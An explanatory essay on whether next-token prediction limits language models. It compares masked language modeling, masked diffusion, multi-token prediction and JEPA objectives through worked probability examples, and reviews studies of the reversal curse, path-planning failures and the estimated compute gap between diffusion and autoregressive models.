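# Alternative pretraining objectives as tests of whether next-token prediction matters

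## What does next-token prediction train a model to do, and why might it matter?

A pretraining objective is the quantity a model learns to minimise on its first, large body of data. Nearly all large language models use next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, the model must assign a high probability to whatever comes next. Critics say this objective limits what language models can understand. Researchers can test this claim because they have also trained models on other objectives.

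*The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, begins with a 1951 experiment in which Claude Shannon of Bell Labs gave people about a hundred characters of a passage and had them guess the next one. With that much context, a competent reader was about as uncertain as someone calling a coin flip. Shannon used the task to measure how predictable English is and did not train a model. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio presented the first neural network that learned by this kind of prediction and beat the word-counting methods of the day. OpenAI later kept the same objective from GPT-1 to GPT-3 while making the models larger and training them on more text.

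### How a language model learns from text

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of "The Earth revolves around the", after which an effective model assigns a high probability to "sun" and much lower probabilities to unrelated words.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors (lists of numbers) from the layer below and computes a new vector for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. A mechanism called attention lets each position use the vectors at other positions. Next-token prediction requires causal attention, in which a position can use only earlier positions, because otherwise the model could copy the answer. Bidirectional attention lets a position use the whole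 sequence.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

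This first phase, pretraining, uses a very large body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the model with smaller sets of chosen examples or with rewards, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. A weakness in a finished chatbot can come from either phase, so most tests of the pretraining objective use models that have only been pretrained.

Researchers study what a model has learned by training probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal representations as input. For example, a probe might predict from the vector at a verb whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it.

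### Four complaints

Critics of next-token prediction make at least four different complaints, and one can be right while the others are wrong. For example, a model trained to predict ten tokens ahead would still learn only from text.

Some critics argue that next-token prediction teaches surface wording rather than abstract states of the world. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the exact token that followed, so if a text continued with "sofa", expecting "couch" does not directly lower the loss. The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence.

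The usual reply is that predicting words well requires knowing about much more than words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence from a geometry proof that breaks off before a symbol. A mathematician can guess from the sentence alone that the symbol names a point. Someone who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain which point. The essay concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. The example is convincing about what near-perfect prediction would require, but less so about what training produces, because the symbol counts no more in the average loss than any other token, and a model can first lower its loss a good deal by learning common phrases.

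A second complaint is that the model learns to look only one step ahead. People often support this by arguing that errors accumulate. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has over an 86% chance of making at least one mistake within 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument concerns generation, when the model continues from its own output, and assumes that the model has already learned to predict each next token well. During training, the model instead always receives the true earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. The more serious possibility is that teacher forcing never produces an accurate predictor.

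The next-token objective does not in itself rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce every long-range pattern in its training text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a stronger result for recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a text one token at a time. They show that optimising next-token prediction yields a model whose output, over a stretch of any chosen length, no test of bounded complexity can distinguish from real text. The required model size grows only polynomially with the length of the stretch. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training produces such a model on a given task, which is where Bachmann and Nagarajan think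 the problem lies.

*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025), a survey of alternative objectives, describes an experiment in which linear probes on the middle layers of GPT-J-6B could predict tokens two or three places ahead. This suggests that a model trained to predict the next token also carries information about later ones. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim take the result as proof that the model plans, but a representation may carry information about likely later words simply because the same context makes them likely.

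The third complaint is that a model may learn a fact only in the direction in which it was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that training a model on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" does not by itself enable it to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" In their main experiment, they trained GPT-3 further on invented facts. Given a description, the model supplied the correct name for 96.7% of prompts when the description had come first in training, but almost never when the name had come first. The same kind of model can reverse a fact given in its prompt, so the failure comes from what training stores, not from a general inability to reverse statements.

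The training objective could explain this failure, because in a sentence that begins with the name, the model is trained to predict the description from the name and never the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was, by its own account, the first attempt to trace the failure partly to the training objective. Berglund and colleagues left open whether other kinds of models share it. They did consider whether GPT-4 often failed to name a celebrity from the name of a parent because post-training might have taught it to withhold information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without post-training showed the same asymmetry.

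The fourth complaint is that language models learn form without meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn how expressions relate to what speakers intend by them. They apply this to any system trained only to predict strings, "sequentially or not". By their argument, the problem is the data, so predicting the same text differently should not help.

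### The alternatives, and what each one tests

Four other objectives have attracted enough work to serve as tests.

- Masked language modeling trains a model to restore a fixed share of hidden tokens from the text on both sides. It tests the complaint about direction, since the hidden word can be the name as well as the description.
- A masked diffusion language model learns to restore tokens at every masking rate from 0 to 100%, so that it can generate text from a fully masked sequence. It tests the complaint about direction in a model that can write, and it also bears on looking ahead, because the model need not produce the beginning of a text before the end.
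- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position, usually through extra output heads. It tests the complaint about looking one step ahead.
- A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict the representation of a missing part of its input rather than the part itself. It tests the complaint about surface wording.

The first three do little to test the complaint about meaning, because they normally learn from the same kind of text. JEPA models often learn from images or video instead. For example, Meta trained V-JEPA to predict abstract representations of the missing parts of videos. This changes both the data and the objective, so either change could explain a success.

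JEPA and next-token prediction may also differ less than LeCun's criticism suggests. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that the next-token loss already has the mathematical form of a JEPA that learns to match the beginning of a document with its continuation. Because the beginning and continuation share an author's wording and style, the paper predicts that the model will use part of its representation to encode style. If that is right, the criticism about surface wording still holds, but only as a criticism of which pieces of data the model learns to match.

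### What changing the objective can show

To test whether next-token prediction causes a limitation, researchers can train two models with the same data, architecture and amount of computation, and change only the objective. If next-token prediction is the cause, the model trained with the other objective should not have the limitation. If both models have it, the cause is something they share.

In their main experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point, and asked for the path that ends at a named goal. The task is trivial when worked backwards from the goal, since only one route leads back to the centre. Models trained in the ordinary way fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. The researchers argue that because teacher forcing reveals the earlier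 steps of the answer, the model can find each later step by looking up one connection in the graph, and never learns to choose the first step, which is the only one that takes planning.

They then replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture. It also failed, so attention was not the cause. When they hid the earlier steps during training, the model had to predict the whole path from the question. It then solved some of the easier graphs, as one would expect if the objective were at fault. But the model also solved the task when they kept next-token prediction and wrote the answers backwards, from the goal to the centre.

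So when a limit disappears under a new objective, that suggests the old objective contributed to it, but doesn't show that the old objective must be replaced. Two other papers support this, since both improved results while still training models to predict the next token. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), models learned to solve longer versions of this path-finding problem with ordinary teacher forcing when the training data included hints about a point further along the path. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) improved performance on reversed facts by training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The fairest claim is that next-token prediction fails on these tasks when the training data is in a particular order.

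Better answers are also weak evidence of better understanding. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models trained with masking objectives could answer reversed questions that models given ordinary training could not. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Using probes, the researchers found that the models seemed to store each direction separately, with little sign of a single fact that served both. This would disappoint a critic who expected a new objective to produce a unified concept of the fact.

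If the limit persists under a different objective, next-token prediction is not the whole cause. The most obvious other candidate is the training text. If writers seldom mention something because every reader already knows it, a model trained to restore hidden words will miss it just as a model trained to predict the next word will, and their shared failure is little evidence about either objective. Testing this explanation requires changing the data while keeping the objective the same. The models may also share an architecture that cannot do the task, or the two objectives may share a flaw, for example if the problem is predicting tokens of any kind.

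An alternative objective may also fail because it is harder to train. On most of Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs, the models that had to predict the whole path could not fit even the training examples, so their failure there is not evidence for next-token prediction.

Experiments can come close to changing only the objective, but they don't fully achieve it. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares one model of each kind, trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories with the same number of layers and training steps. The diffusion model still needed bidirectional attention and an extra component that indicated how much of the text was hidden, and it had 31.6% more parameters.

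Comparing objectives at equal computation can also mislead, because some objectives learn more slowly. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines an estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training computation as next-token prediction, and still finds a factor of 12.8 after measuring the loss more exactly. A diffusion model trained with equal computation can therefore do worse on a test because it is less far along in its training, and a reader could easily mistake this for a limit on what its objective can teach.

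## Do the alternative objectives ask for the same knowledge?

With unlimited data and a large enough model, perfect training on either next-token prediction or masked diffusion would produce the exact probability of every possible text. The two objectives therefore differ only in how hard those probabilities are to learn. Other pairs of objectives can also differ in what a perfectly trained model would learn.

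### The five losses

The tokens of a text are x₁ to xₙ, and p(a | b) is the probability that a model assigns to a given b. Each loss below is for a single text, and training lowers the average loss over all texts. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the first two losses, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the third.

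- Next-token prediction: −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i.
- Masked language modeling: −Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the fixed share of positions that are hidden.
- Masked diffusion: −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), again summed over the hidden positions. For each text, the training procedure picks a random masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t.
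- Multi-token prediction with k heads: −Σ [log p₁(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ) + … + log pₖ(xᵢ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xᵢ)], summed over every position i. A head is the last part of the network, which turns a representation into probabilities. Each head predicts a token at a different distance.
- Latent prediction by squared error, as in a JEPA: ‖f(visible part) − g(missing part)‖². The encoder g turns the missing part into a vector, and f tries to predict that vector from the visible part. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors.

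Kuleshov and colleagues point out that the masked diffusion loss is the loss of BERT, the best-known masked language model, averaged over all masking rates. Dividing by the masking rate t compensates for texts with few hidden tokens contributing few terms to the sum.

The first four losses all use the logarithm of a probability. For any given context, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the true probabilities in every training context. These four objectives differ only in which contexts they include and which tokens the model must predict from them.

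### Predicting in any order

Suppose a language had only four texts, each two words long, with these probabilities:

| | tea | soup | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An ideal next-token model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 as the first word. Two thirds of the texts that begin with "hot" continue with "tea", so the model gives "hot tea" a probability of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. An ideal model that predicts from right to left gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 as the last word. Of the texts that end in "tea", 80% begin with "hot", so this model also gives "hot tea" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

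The chain rule of probability guarantees this agreement for every order of prediction and for texts of every length. An ideal model's average total loss for the two words is also the same in both directions, at 1.280 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). From left to right, this is 0.673 for the first word plus 0.607 for the second, and from right to left, it is 0.693 for the second word plus 0.587 for the first.

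So an ideal left-to-right model already contains the backward probabilities. To find how often "hot" comes before "tea", one divides the model's probability for "hot tea" by its total probability for all texts that end in "tea", which gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. This is easy with two possible first words, but getting from a description back to a name this way would require comparing every possible name. The objective does not rule out the backward information, so the complaint that next-token models learn facts in one direction is about what they store in practice and how easily they can use it.

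Masked language modeling is a harder case. If training always hides exactly one of the two words, the model learns that "tea" follows "hot" two thirds of the time and that "hot" precedes "tea" 80% of the time, but it never has to predict a word without seeing the other. What it learns still determines the four probabilities in the table, because "hot tea" must be twice as common as "hot soup" and four times as common as "cold tea", and "cold soup" three times as common as "cold tea".

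But a fixed masking rate can leave the probabilities of whole texts undetermined. If the language had only "hot tea" and "cold soup", and one word were hidden, the visible word would always determine it, so the model would never learn which text was more common. With three-word texts and two hidden words, the model would learn how words pair up but could miss patterns that involve all three. This is one reason masked language models are poorly suited to writing.

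### Masked diffusion as prediction in random order

Varying the masking rate fills this gap. In the two-word language, a masking rate of t hides both words with probability t², and hides only the first word with probability t(1 − t), and likewise for only the second. After dividing by t and averaging over all rates from 0 to 1, each of these three cases has a weight of one half. The loss for "hot tea" is then half the sum of four terms:

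−log p(hot) − log p(tea | hot) − log p(tea) − log p(hot | tea)

The first two terms are the left-to-right loss and the last two are the right-to-left loss. The masked diffusion loss is the average of the two. For an ideal model, both losses are 0.916, the negative logarithm of 0.4, so their average is too.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *DUEL*. If a model reveals the tokens of an n-token text one at a time in a uniformly random order, the chance that it first reveals a particular set of s tokens and then a particular next one is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Averaging the diffusion loss over masking rates gives the prediction of that token from that set the same weight. The masked diffusion loss therefore equals the average loss over all token orders.

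Researchers trained models on random orders before masked diffusion. XLNet (2019) learned to predict the tokens of each text in shuffled order. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the names "masked diffusion model" and "any-order autoregressive model" interchangeably. The orders can also have different weights. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows that hiding positions at different rates changes how much each order counts, and *Set Diffusion* (2026) extends the equivalence to any choice of weights. Giving all the weight to the left-to-right order yields next-token prediction.

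The average is only a bound on how well a diffusion model predicts, because a real model may give different probabilities in different orders. Suppose an imperfect model gives "hot tea" a probability of 0.4 from left to right but 0.3 from right to left. If it generates in a random order, it produces "hot tea" with probability 0.35, which corresponds to a loss of 1.050. The training loss averages the logarithms instead and comes to 1.060. The two agree only if every order gives the same probability, as it would for an ideal model. (Turok and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a model along the one order it uses to generate.)

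### Predicting several words at once

A multi-token model with two heads predicts both words from an empty context. The first head learns to give "hot" a probability of 0.6, and the second learns to give "tea" a probability of 0.5. Both probabilities are correct, but if the model picked the two words independently, it would produce "hot tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.4, and "cold tea" twice as often as it should.

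A model trained with multi-token prediction can still recover all four probabilities by writing one word at a time, because it keeps its next-token head. Once "hot" is in place, that head gives "tea" a probability of 2/3. The second head adds no knowledge that an ideal next-token model lacks, because its 0.5 for "tea" follows from the next-token probabilities, as 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4. If the extra heads help, they must do so by changing what the shared layers learn from limited training, or by making generation faster.

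Diffusion models have the same problem when they fill in several words in one step, because they draw each word independently. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which can result when "she sells" and "they sell" are both likely. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains that a model can have the right probabilities at every position and still break rules that link positions, such as subject-verb agreement.

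*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) separates this problem from imperfect training. The experiment used text from a Markov chain, an artificial process in which each token depends only on the one before, so exact probabilities could replace a trained network. Generating in a few steps still produced the wrong distribution, and the error vanished only as the number of steps approached the number of tokens. A diffusion model that writes incoherently in a few steps may therefore have learned the language well. Its objective trained it to predict "tea" after "hot", and it can use that prediction if it fills in one word at a time.

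### Predicting a representation

Latent prediction can change what an ideal model learns. Suppose the encoder represents "tea" as +1 and "soup" as −1, and the word after "hot" is "tea" two thirds of the time and "soup" one third. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. No word has this representation, so the model needs another component to produce either word.

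With only two words, one can recover the probability of 2/3 from the mean of +1/3. If there is a third word, "water", represented as 0, the mean is ambiguous, because +1/3 could also mean that "tea" has a probability of 1/3 and "water" 2/3. But if each word had its own coordinate in the vector, the mean would be the list of probabilities. So under squared error, the information an ideal model retains depends on the representation it has to predict.

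In a JEPA, the encoder learns its representation during training, so it could make prediction easier by giving "tea" and "soup" the same vector, discarding the difference between them. Supporters of JEPAs see this as an advantage, because they think a model of the world should ignore details it cannot predict. But an encoder that gave every input the same vector would bring the loss to zero without the model learning anything, so JEPAs need some further mechanism to prevent this.

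A model trained with squared error does not always produce an average. Li and colleagues describe diffusion models trained with squared error to remove noise added to word vectors. Such a model starts from a random point and removes noise over many steps, so it can end near one word rather than halfway between two.

### Why equivalent objectives still train different models

Next-token prediction and masked diffusion thus have the same ideal solution, and multi-token prediction includes it through its next-token head. Masked language modeling at a fixed masking rate is consistent with this solution but may not fully determine it. Latent prediction has a different ideal solution, which depends on the encoder. If objectives with the same ideal solution produce different models, the difference must come from limited data, limited model size or optimisation.

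One reason is that a masked diffusion model has many more predictions to learn. For a text of ten tokens, a next-token model learns ten predictions, one for each position. A masked diffusion model may have to predict any hidden token from any set of visible ones, which makes 5,120 predictions. A small model must share its parameters among all of them, and with limited data it sees examples of only a small fraction.

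Some of these predictions are also much harder to compute. If a text gives a password followed by its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the password, it is easy to predict the hash from the password but practically impossible to predict the password from the hash. By the chain rule, the text has the same probability in either order, but the rule doesn't account for how much computation each prediction takes.

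*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) shows that the difficulty also arises in less contrived data. In one of its constructions, random tokens are followed by tokens that record simple facts about them, such as whether two of them differ. Predicting such a text from left to right is easy. But when the random tokens are hidden and some of the facts remain visible, the model has to solve a puzzle much like colouring a map so that neighbours differ. The paper proves, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that no efficient algorithm can do this at some masking rates.

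Their experiment on ordinary text isolates the effect of token order fairly well. They trained transformers with causal attention, using the same data and settings, but rearranged the positions of the tokens before training. They also replaced the usual way of encoding positions because it favours left-to-right order. By the chain rule, the lowest achievable loss is the same for every arrangement. In practice, models trained on a random arrangement had a higher loss for the same amount of computation, and the gap narrowed as the arrangement came closer to normal reading order. The diffusion model, which had to learn every order, did not do much worse than models that learned a single random one. This suggests that much of its disadvantage comes from predicting text out of order, and less from having to learn many orders.

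The trained models also assign the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which they predict its tokens, which an ideal model would not do. Kim and colleagues measured one diffusion model's loss at 3.171 from left to right and 3.245 in random order. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, found a larger gap in LLaDA-2.1-mini, another masked diffusion model. Yao had the model score the true continuations of 1,000 web passages and changed only the order in which it saw the tokens. Its average log probability per token fell from −3.00 from left to right to −3.49 when the least confident position always came first, a factor of about 1.6 in probability per token on average. No one would use the second order to generate text. Yao also changed the order only within blocks of 32 tokens, so the test does not cover orders that jump around the whole text.

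These differences can matter a great deal. On Sudoku, Kim and colleagues' diffusion model solved under 7% of puzzles when it filled in the cells in random order. With no further training, the same model solved almost 90% when it started each step with the cell that had the largest gap in probability between its top two guesses. The model had therefore learned enough in training to solve most of the puzzles, but only if it filled in the cells in certain orders.

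Results on training compute fit this explanation. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* also tested block diffusion, in which a model writes blocks of text from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. Smaller blocks bring the order closer to that of next-token prediction. The compute multiple fell from 12.8 for diffusion over the whole text to 9.6 with blocks of 32 tokens and 4.1 with blocks of four, even though training in blocks roughly doubled the computation per step.

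The same study shows how optimisation can matter on its own. The researchers left out the factor of 1/t in training to make the loss less noisy. Leaving it out doesn't change the ideal solution, since the true probabilities minimise each term separately, but it changes how much each kind of error counts while the model is still learning.

### The cost of answering from a prefix

A user usually gives a language model the beginning of a text and wants the rest, and next-token prediction trains the model to do this. Masked diffusion mostly trains a model to fill gaps when some of the later text is visible, which is easier. In the two-word language, for example, uncertainty about the first word averages 0.587 nats when the second word is visible and 0.673 nats when it is not.

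*Objective-Induced Conditional Mismatch in Sequence Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls the resulting difficulty the future marginalisation barrier. Marginalising means averaging over the possibilities for something unknown. A model that could only predict the first word from the second would have to average over both possible second words to calculate how often a text begins with "hot": 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. In a longer text it would have to average over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

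An ideal masked diffusion model would not face this barrier, because its training includes cases where everything after the prefix is hidden. Such cases are rare, though: for a text of 20 tokens, random masking leaves exactly the first ten visible about once in 3.9 million draws. A real model must therefore rely mostly on what it learned from texts with scattered gaps. It can also write a continuation step by step, which approximates the average. However, *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* warns that this can increase the uncertainty, because the model then conditions on its own guesses about later text as if they were given.

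The workshop paper links the mismatch to differences inside the models. Diffusion-trained models had representations spread more evenly across directions, weaker attention circuits for carrying information in one direction, and less compression of the context than models trained on next-token prediction. This association does not establish that the mismatch caused the differences. The researchers then hid later positions more often than earlier ones, which partly restored the directional structure and improved prediction from a prefix in small controlled tests. This change leaves the ideal solution the same as long as every pattern of hidden tokens can still occur, so the improvement must come from how a limited model learns.

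Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models*, went further and kept the whole beginning of each text visible while training the model to restore the rest. They also added next-token training on the beginning. In matched experiments, their models did better at reasoning and coding than models with ordinary diffusion training, with no change to how they generated text. The researchers also tested how well the models could restore the end of a text as more of its beginning was hidden. Their models did better when the beginning was intact, but worse once enough of it was hidden.

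## What makes a comparison between objectives fair?

Researchers rarely manage to change the objective alone. Masked diffusion models usually also have bidirectional attention and different ways of scoring and generating text. Any of these can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the objective. The best-studied case is the estimated 16-fold compute gap between masked diffusion and next-token prediction. In a later study, the estimate ranged from 3.0 to 17.8, depending on the scoring method and how closely the diffusion models resembled next-token models.

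### What else changes with the objective

Seven things often differ between models that are supposed to differ only in their objective.

- Attention and architecture: If a masked model represents a sentence better, the reason may be its bidirectional attention rather than its objective.
- Training compute: Equal numbers of training steps can hide unequal costs, because a step of one kind of training may take twice as much computation as a step of another.
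- Data: Models may learn from different texts, or get different amounts of practice from the same text. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* notes that a next-token model predicts almost every token it reads, a masked diffusion model about half on average, and a traditional masked language model 15–25%.
- Initial weights: Some diffusion models, such as Dream, start from the weights of a trained next-token model. If such a model resembles next-token models, it may have inherited the resemblance.
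- Scoring rule: Many multiple-choice tests take the answer with the highest likelihood as the model's choice, and there are several ways to calculate this for a diffusion model. Turok and colleagues changed only the calculation and raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from 55.4% to 65.1% on reading questions from the US law school entrance exam.
- Decoding method: The settings for generating text can reverse a ranking. The any-order GPT paper compared two diffusion models by how unpredictable a separate model found their text. With plain sampling, the one with causal attention scored 136 and the bidirectional one 82, where lower is better. When both favoured likelier words more strongly, the scores were 4.6 and 5.1.
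- Post-training: Fine-tuning can remove a weakness that pretraining left, or teach one model an ability that the other never had the chance to learn.

### How researchers measured the compute gap

In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled several of these factors. They trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same 627-billion-token dataset, with the same tokenizer, depth, width and number of attention heads. Apart from the objective, the models differed in their attention, and the diffusion models had an extra vocabulary entry for the mask.

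IsoFLOP curves compare models at equal computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND of them. A fixed budget of FLOPs can train a small model on many tokens or a large model on few. The loss is high if the model is too small to learn enough from its data, or so large that the budget covers too few tokens. Plotting the loss against model size therefore gives a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best loss achievable with that budget.

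Comparing the best model for each objective at a given compute budget is fairer than comparing models of one size, because the best size can depend on the objective. Nie and colleagues found that the best diffusion model for a given budget had about half as many parameters as the best next-token model. They repeated this comparison for budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and fitted a power law to the best losses for each objective. The compute multiple is how many times more computation the diffusion models need to reach the same loss as the next-token models.

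Turok and colleagues re-scored the models that Nie and colleagues had released. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best loss was 2.436 nats per token for next-token prediction and 2.897 for masked diffusion. The diffusion loss was proportional to C^−0.0626, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation lowered it by only 13%. Masked diffusion would therefore need (2.897/2.436)^(1/0.0626) = 15.9 times as much computation to reach the next-token loss, which is where the 16 comes from.

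Because loss falls so slowly, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the multiple. If the diffusion loss were 1% lower, the multiple would be 13.5 instead of 15.9.

### Exact likelihood and the ELBO

Nie and colleagues calculated the likelihood of their next-token models exactly, but scored the diffusion models with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average over random token orders described in the previous section. The ELBO is only a lower bound on the likelihood, and it assumes that the model generates tokens in random order, whereas most diffusion models begin with the positions where they are most confident.

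Using a bound and scoring the wrong order are separate sources of error. In the earlier "hot tea" example, the imperfect model's loss was 1.060 by the ELBO and 1.050 by the exact calculation for random order. If the model always wrote from left to right, its exact loss would be 0.916. For a model used this way, the bound adds 0.010 to the loss and scoring the wrong order adds 0.134.

Turok and colleagues calculate the exact likelihood under a particular decoding order by replaying how the model would generate the text:

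1. They hide every token and run the model.
2. The decoding rule picks a position, for example the one where the model is most confident.
3. They record the log probability that the model gives to the true token there.
4. They reveal the true token and repeat until the text is complete, then add up the log probabilities.

The rule always makes the same choice when the same tokens are visible, so the model could have produced the text in only one order, and there is no need to average over orders. Turok and colleagues applied the method to Nie and colleagues' models, revealing tokens from left to right. With no change to the models, the diffusion loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs fell from 2.897 to 2.825, and the compute multiple from 15.9 to 9.4.

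An exact likelihood depends on both the model and the decoding rule. In Yao's experiment, LLaDA-2.1-mini predicted worse when the least confident position came first, which shows that a bad rule can make the same model look much weaker. A researcher who tried many rules and reported the best would give diffusion an advantage that a next-token model cannot have, because it has only one order. Turok and colleagues chose left-to-right order for this comparison because it is closest to how next-token models generate. This is a reasonable way to compare the two objectives, but it may not reflect how people use diffusion models.

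The method also cannot score a model that picks positions at random or returns to revise tokens it has already written. It is slow on long texts, because a diffusion model that reveals one token at a time must run once per token, while a next-token model can score the whole text in one run.

Scoring can also favour one model when only that model is scored with a technique that improves its accuracy. Nie and colleagues used guidance, which compares the model's predictions with the question visible and with it hidden, then strengthens the question's influence. This raised their diffusion model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 27.0% to 34.2%. Researchers have proposed similar techniques for next-token models, so a fair comparison would use one for both models or for neither.

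### The 2026 re-study

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* repeated the comparison in October 2026 with 1,741 newly trained models of ten kinds. Ordinary masked diffusion needed 17.8 times as much computation as next-token prediction when the models were evaluated by the ELBO, and 12.8 times as much when the same models were evaluated by exact likelihood.

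The researchers counted computation more carefully than Nie and colleagues. The 6ND formula omits the computation attention uses to compare positions, which was 29% of the training total in a 19-million-parameter diffusion model and 17% in a next-token model of the same size. The formula therefore understates the computation diffusion needs, especially in small models.

They also calculated the multiple differently. Nie and colleagues extrapolated the diffusion curve well beyond their largest tested budget to find where it would reach the next-token loss. The re-study started from the diffusion loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and found the smaller budget at which next-token models had already reached it, which keeps the calculation within the tested range. With the older method, the re-study's exact figure would have been 10.5, much closer to Turok and colleagues' 9.4. The two studies also used different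 decoding rules and training losses, which could explain the remaining difference.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but both studies found that the ELBO exaggerated it. Exact scoring reduced the multiple by 28% in the re-study and by 41% in Turok and colleagues' analysis. The re-study trained each configuration once and used the same learning rate and batch size throughout. If those settings suited one objective better than the other, tuning could explain part of the remaining gap.

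### Block diffusion

The re-study also tested block diffusion, which generates blocks from left to right but can restore the tokens within each block in any order. Training requires an intact copy of each text, which supplies the earlier blocks, and a masked copy, which the model must restore. In the basic design, both copies pass through the whole network, so each training step takes about twice as much compute.

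An encoder-decoder design reduces this cost by splitting the layers into two groups. The encoder processes the intact copy, and the decoder restores the masked copy with the help of the encoder's output. The re-study found the following compute multiples at 10²⁰ FLOPs:

| Tokens per block | One network, ELBO | One network, exact | Encoder-decoder, ELBO | Encoder-decoder, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
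| Whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | – | – |
| 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The scoring rule affects how useful a design appears. Dividing the text into blocks of 32 lowers the multiple only slightly under the ELBO, from 17.8 to 16.5, but cuts it by a quarter under exact likelihood.

Smaller blocks change the objective, so the drop from 12.8 to 3.0 doesn't mean that researchers found a way to train the same objective four times as efficiently. If each block contained one token, the model would predict every token from the true tokens before it, which is next-token prediction. A block of four has 32 combinations of a hidden token and a set of visible tokens in the block, compared with four predictions for a next-token model. A block of 32 has about 69 billion combinations. Small blocks therefore remove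 most of the out-of-order prediction that distinguishes masked diffusion from next-token prediction.

Comparing the two designs with the same block size and scoring rule shows the benefit of the encoder-decoder more clearly. The encoder-decoder reduces the multiple from 9.6 to 7.8 for blocks of 32 and from 4.1 to 3.0 for blocks of four. The next-token models did not get a new architecture, and the researchers trained only 43 of them. They trained 1,449 encoder-decoder models because they tried many ways of splitting the layers and kept the best at each size. This extra search probably made little difference, since a simple formula for splitting the layers came within 0.005 nats of the best split in 84% of cases, and 0.005 nats is worth only about 3% in computation.

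The most relevant figure in the table for testing the objective is 12.8. The 3.0 figure is of practical interest because it measures how much extra training it takes to get a model that can write up to four tokens at once.

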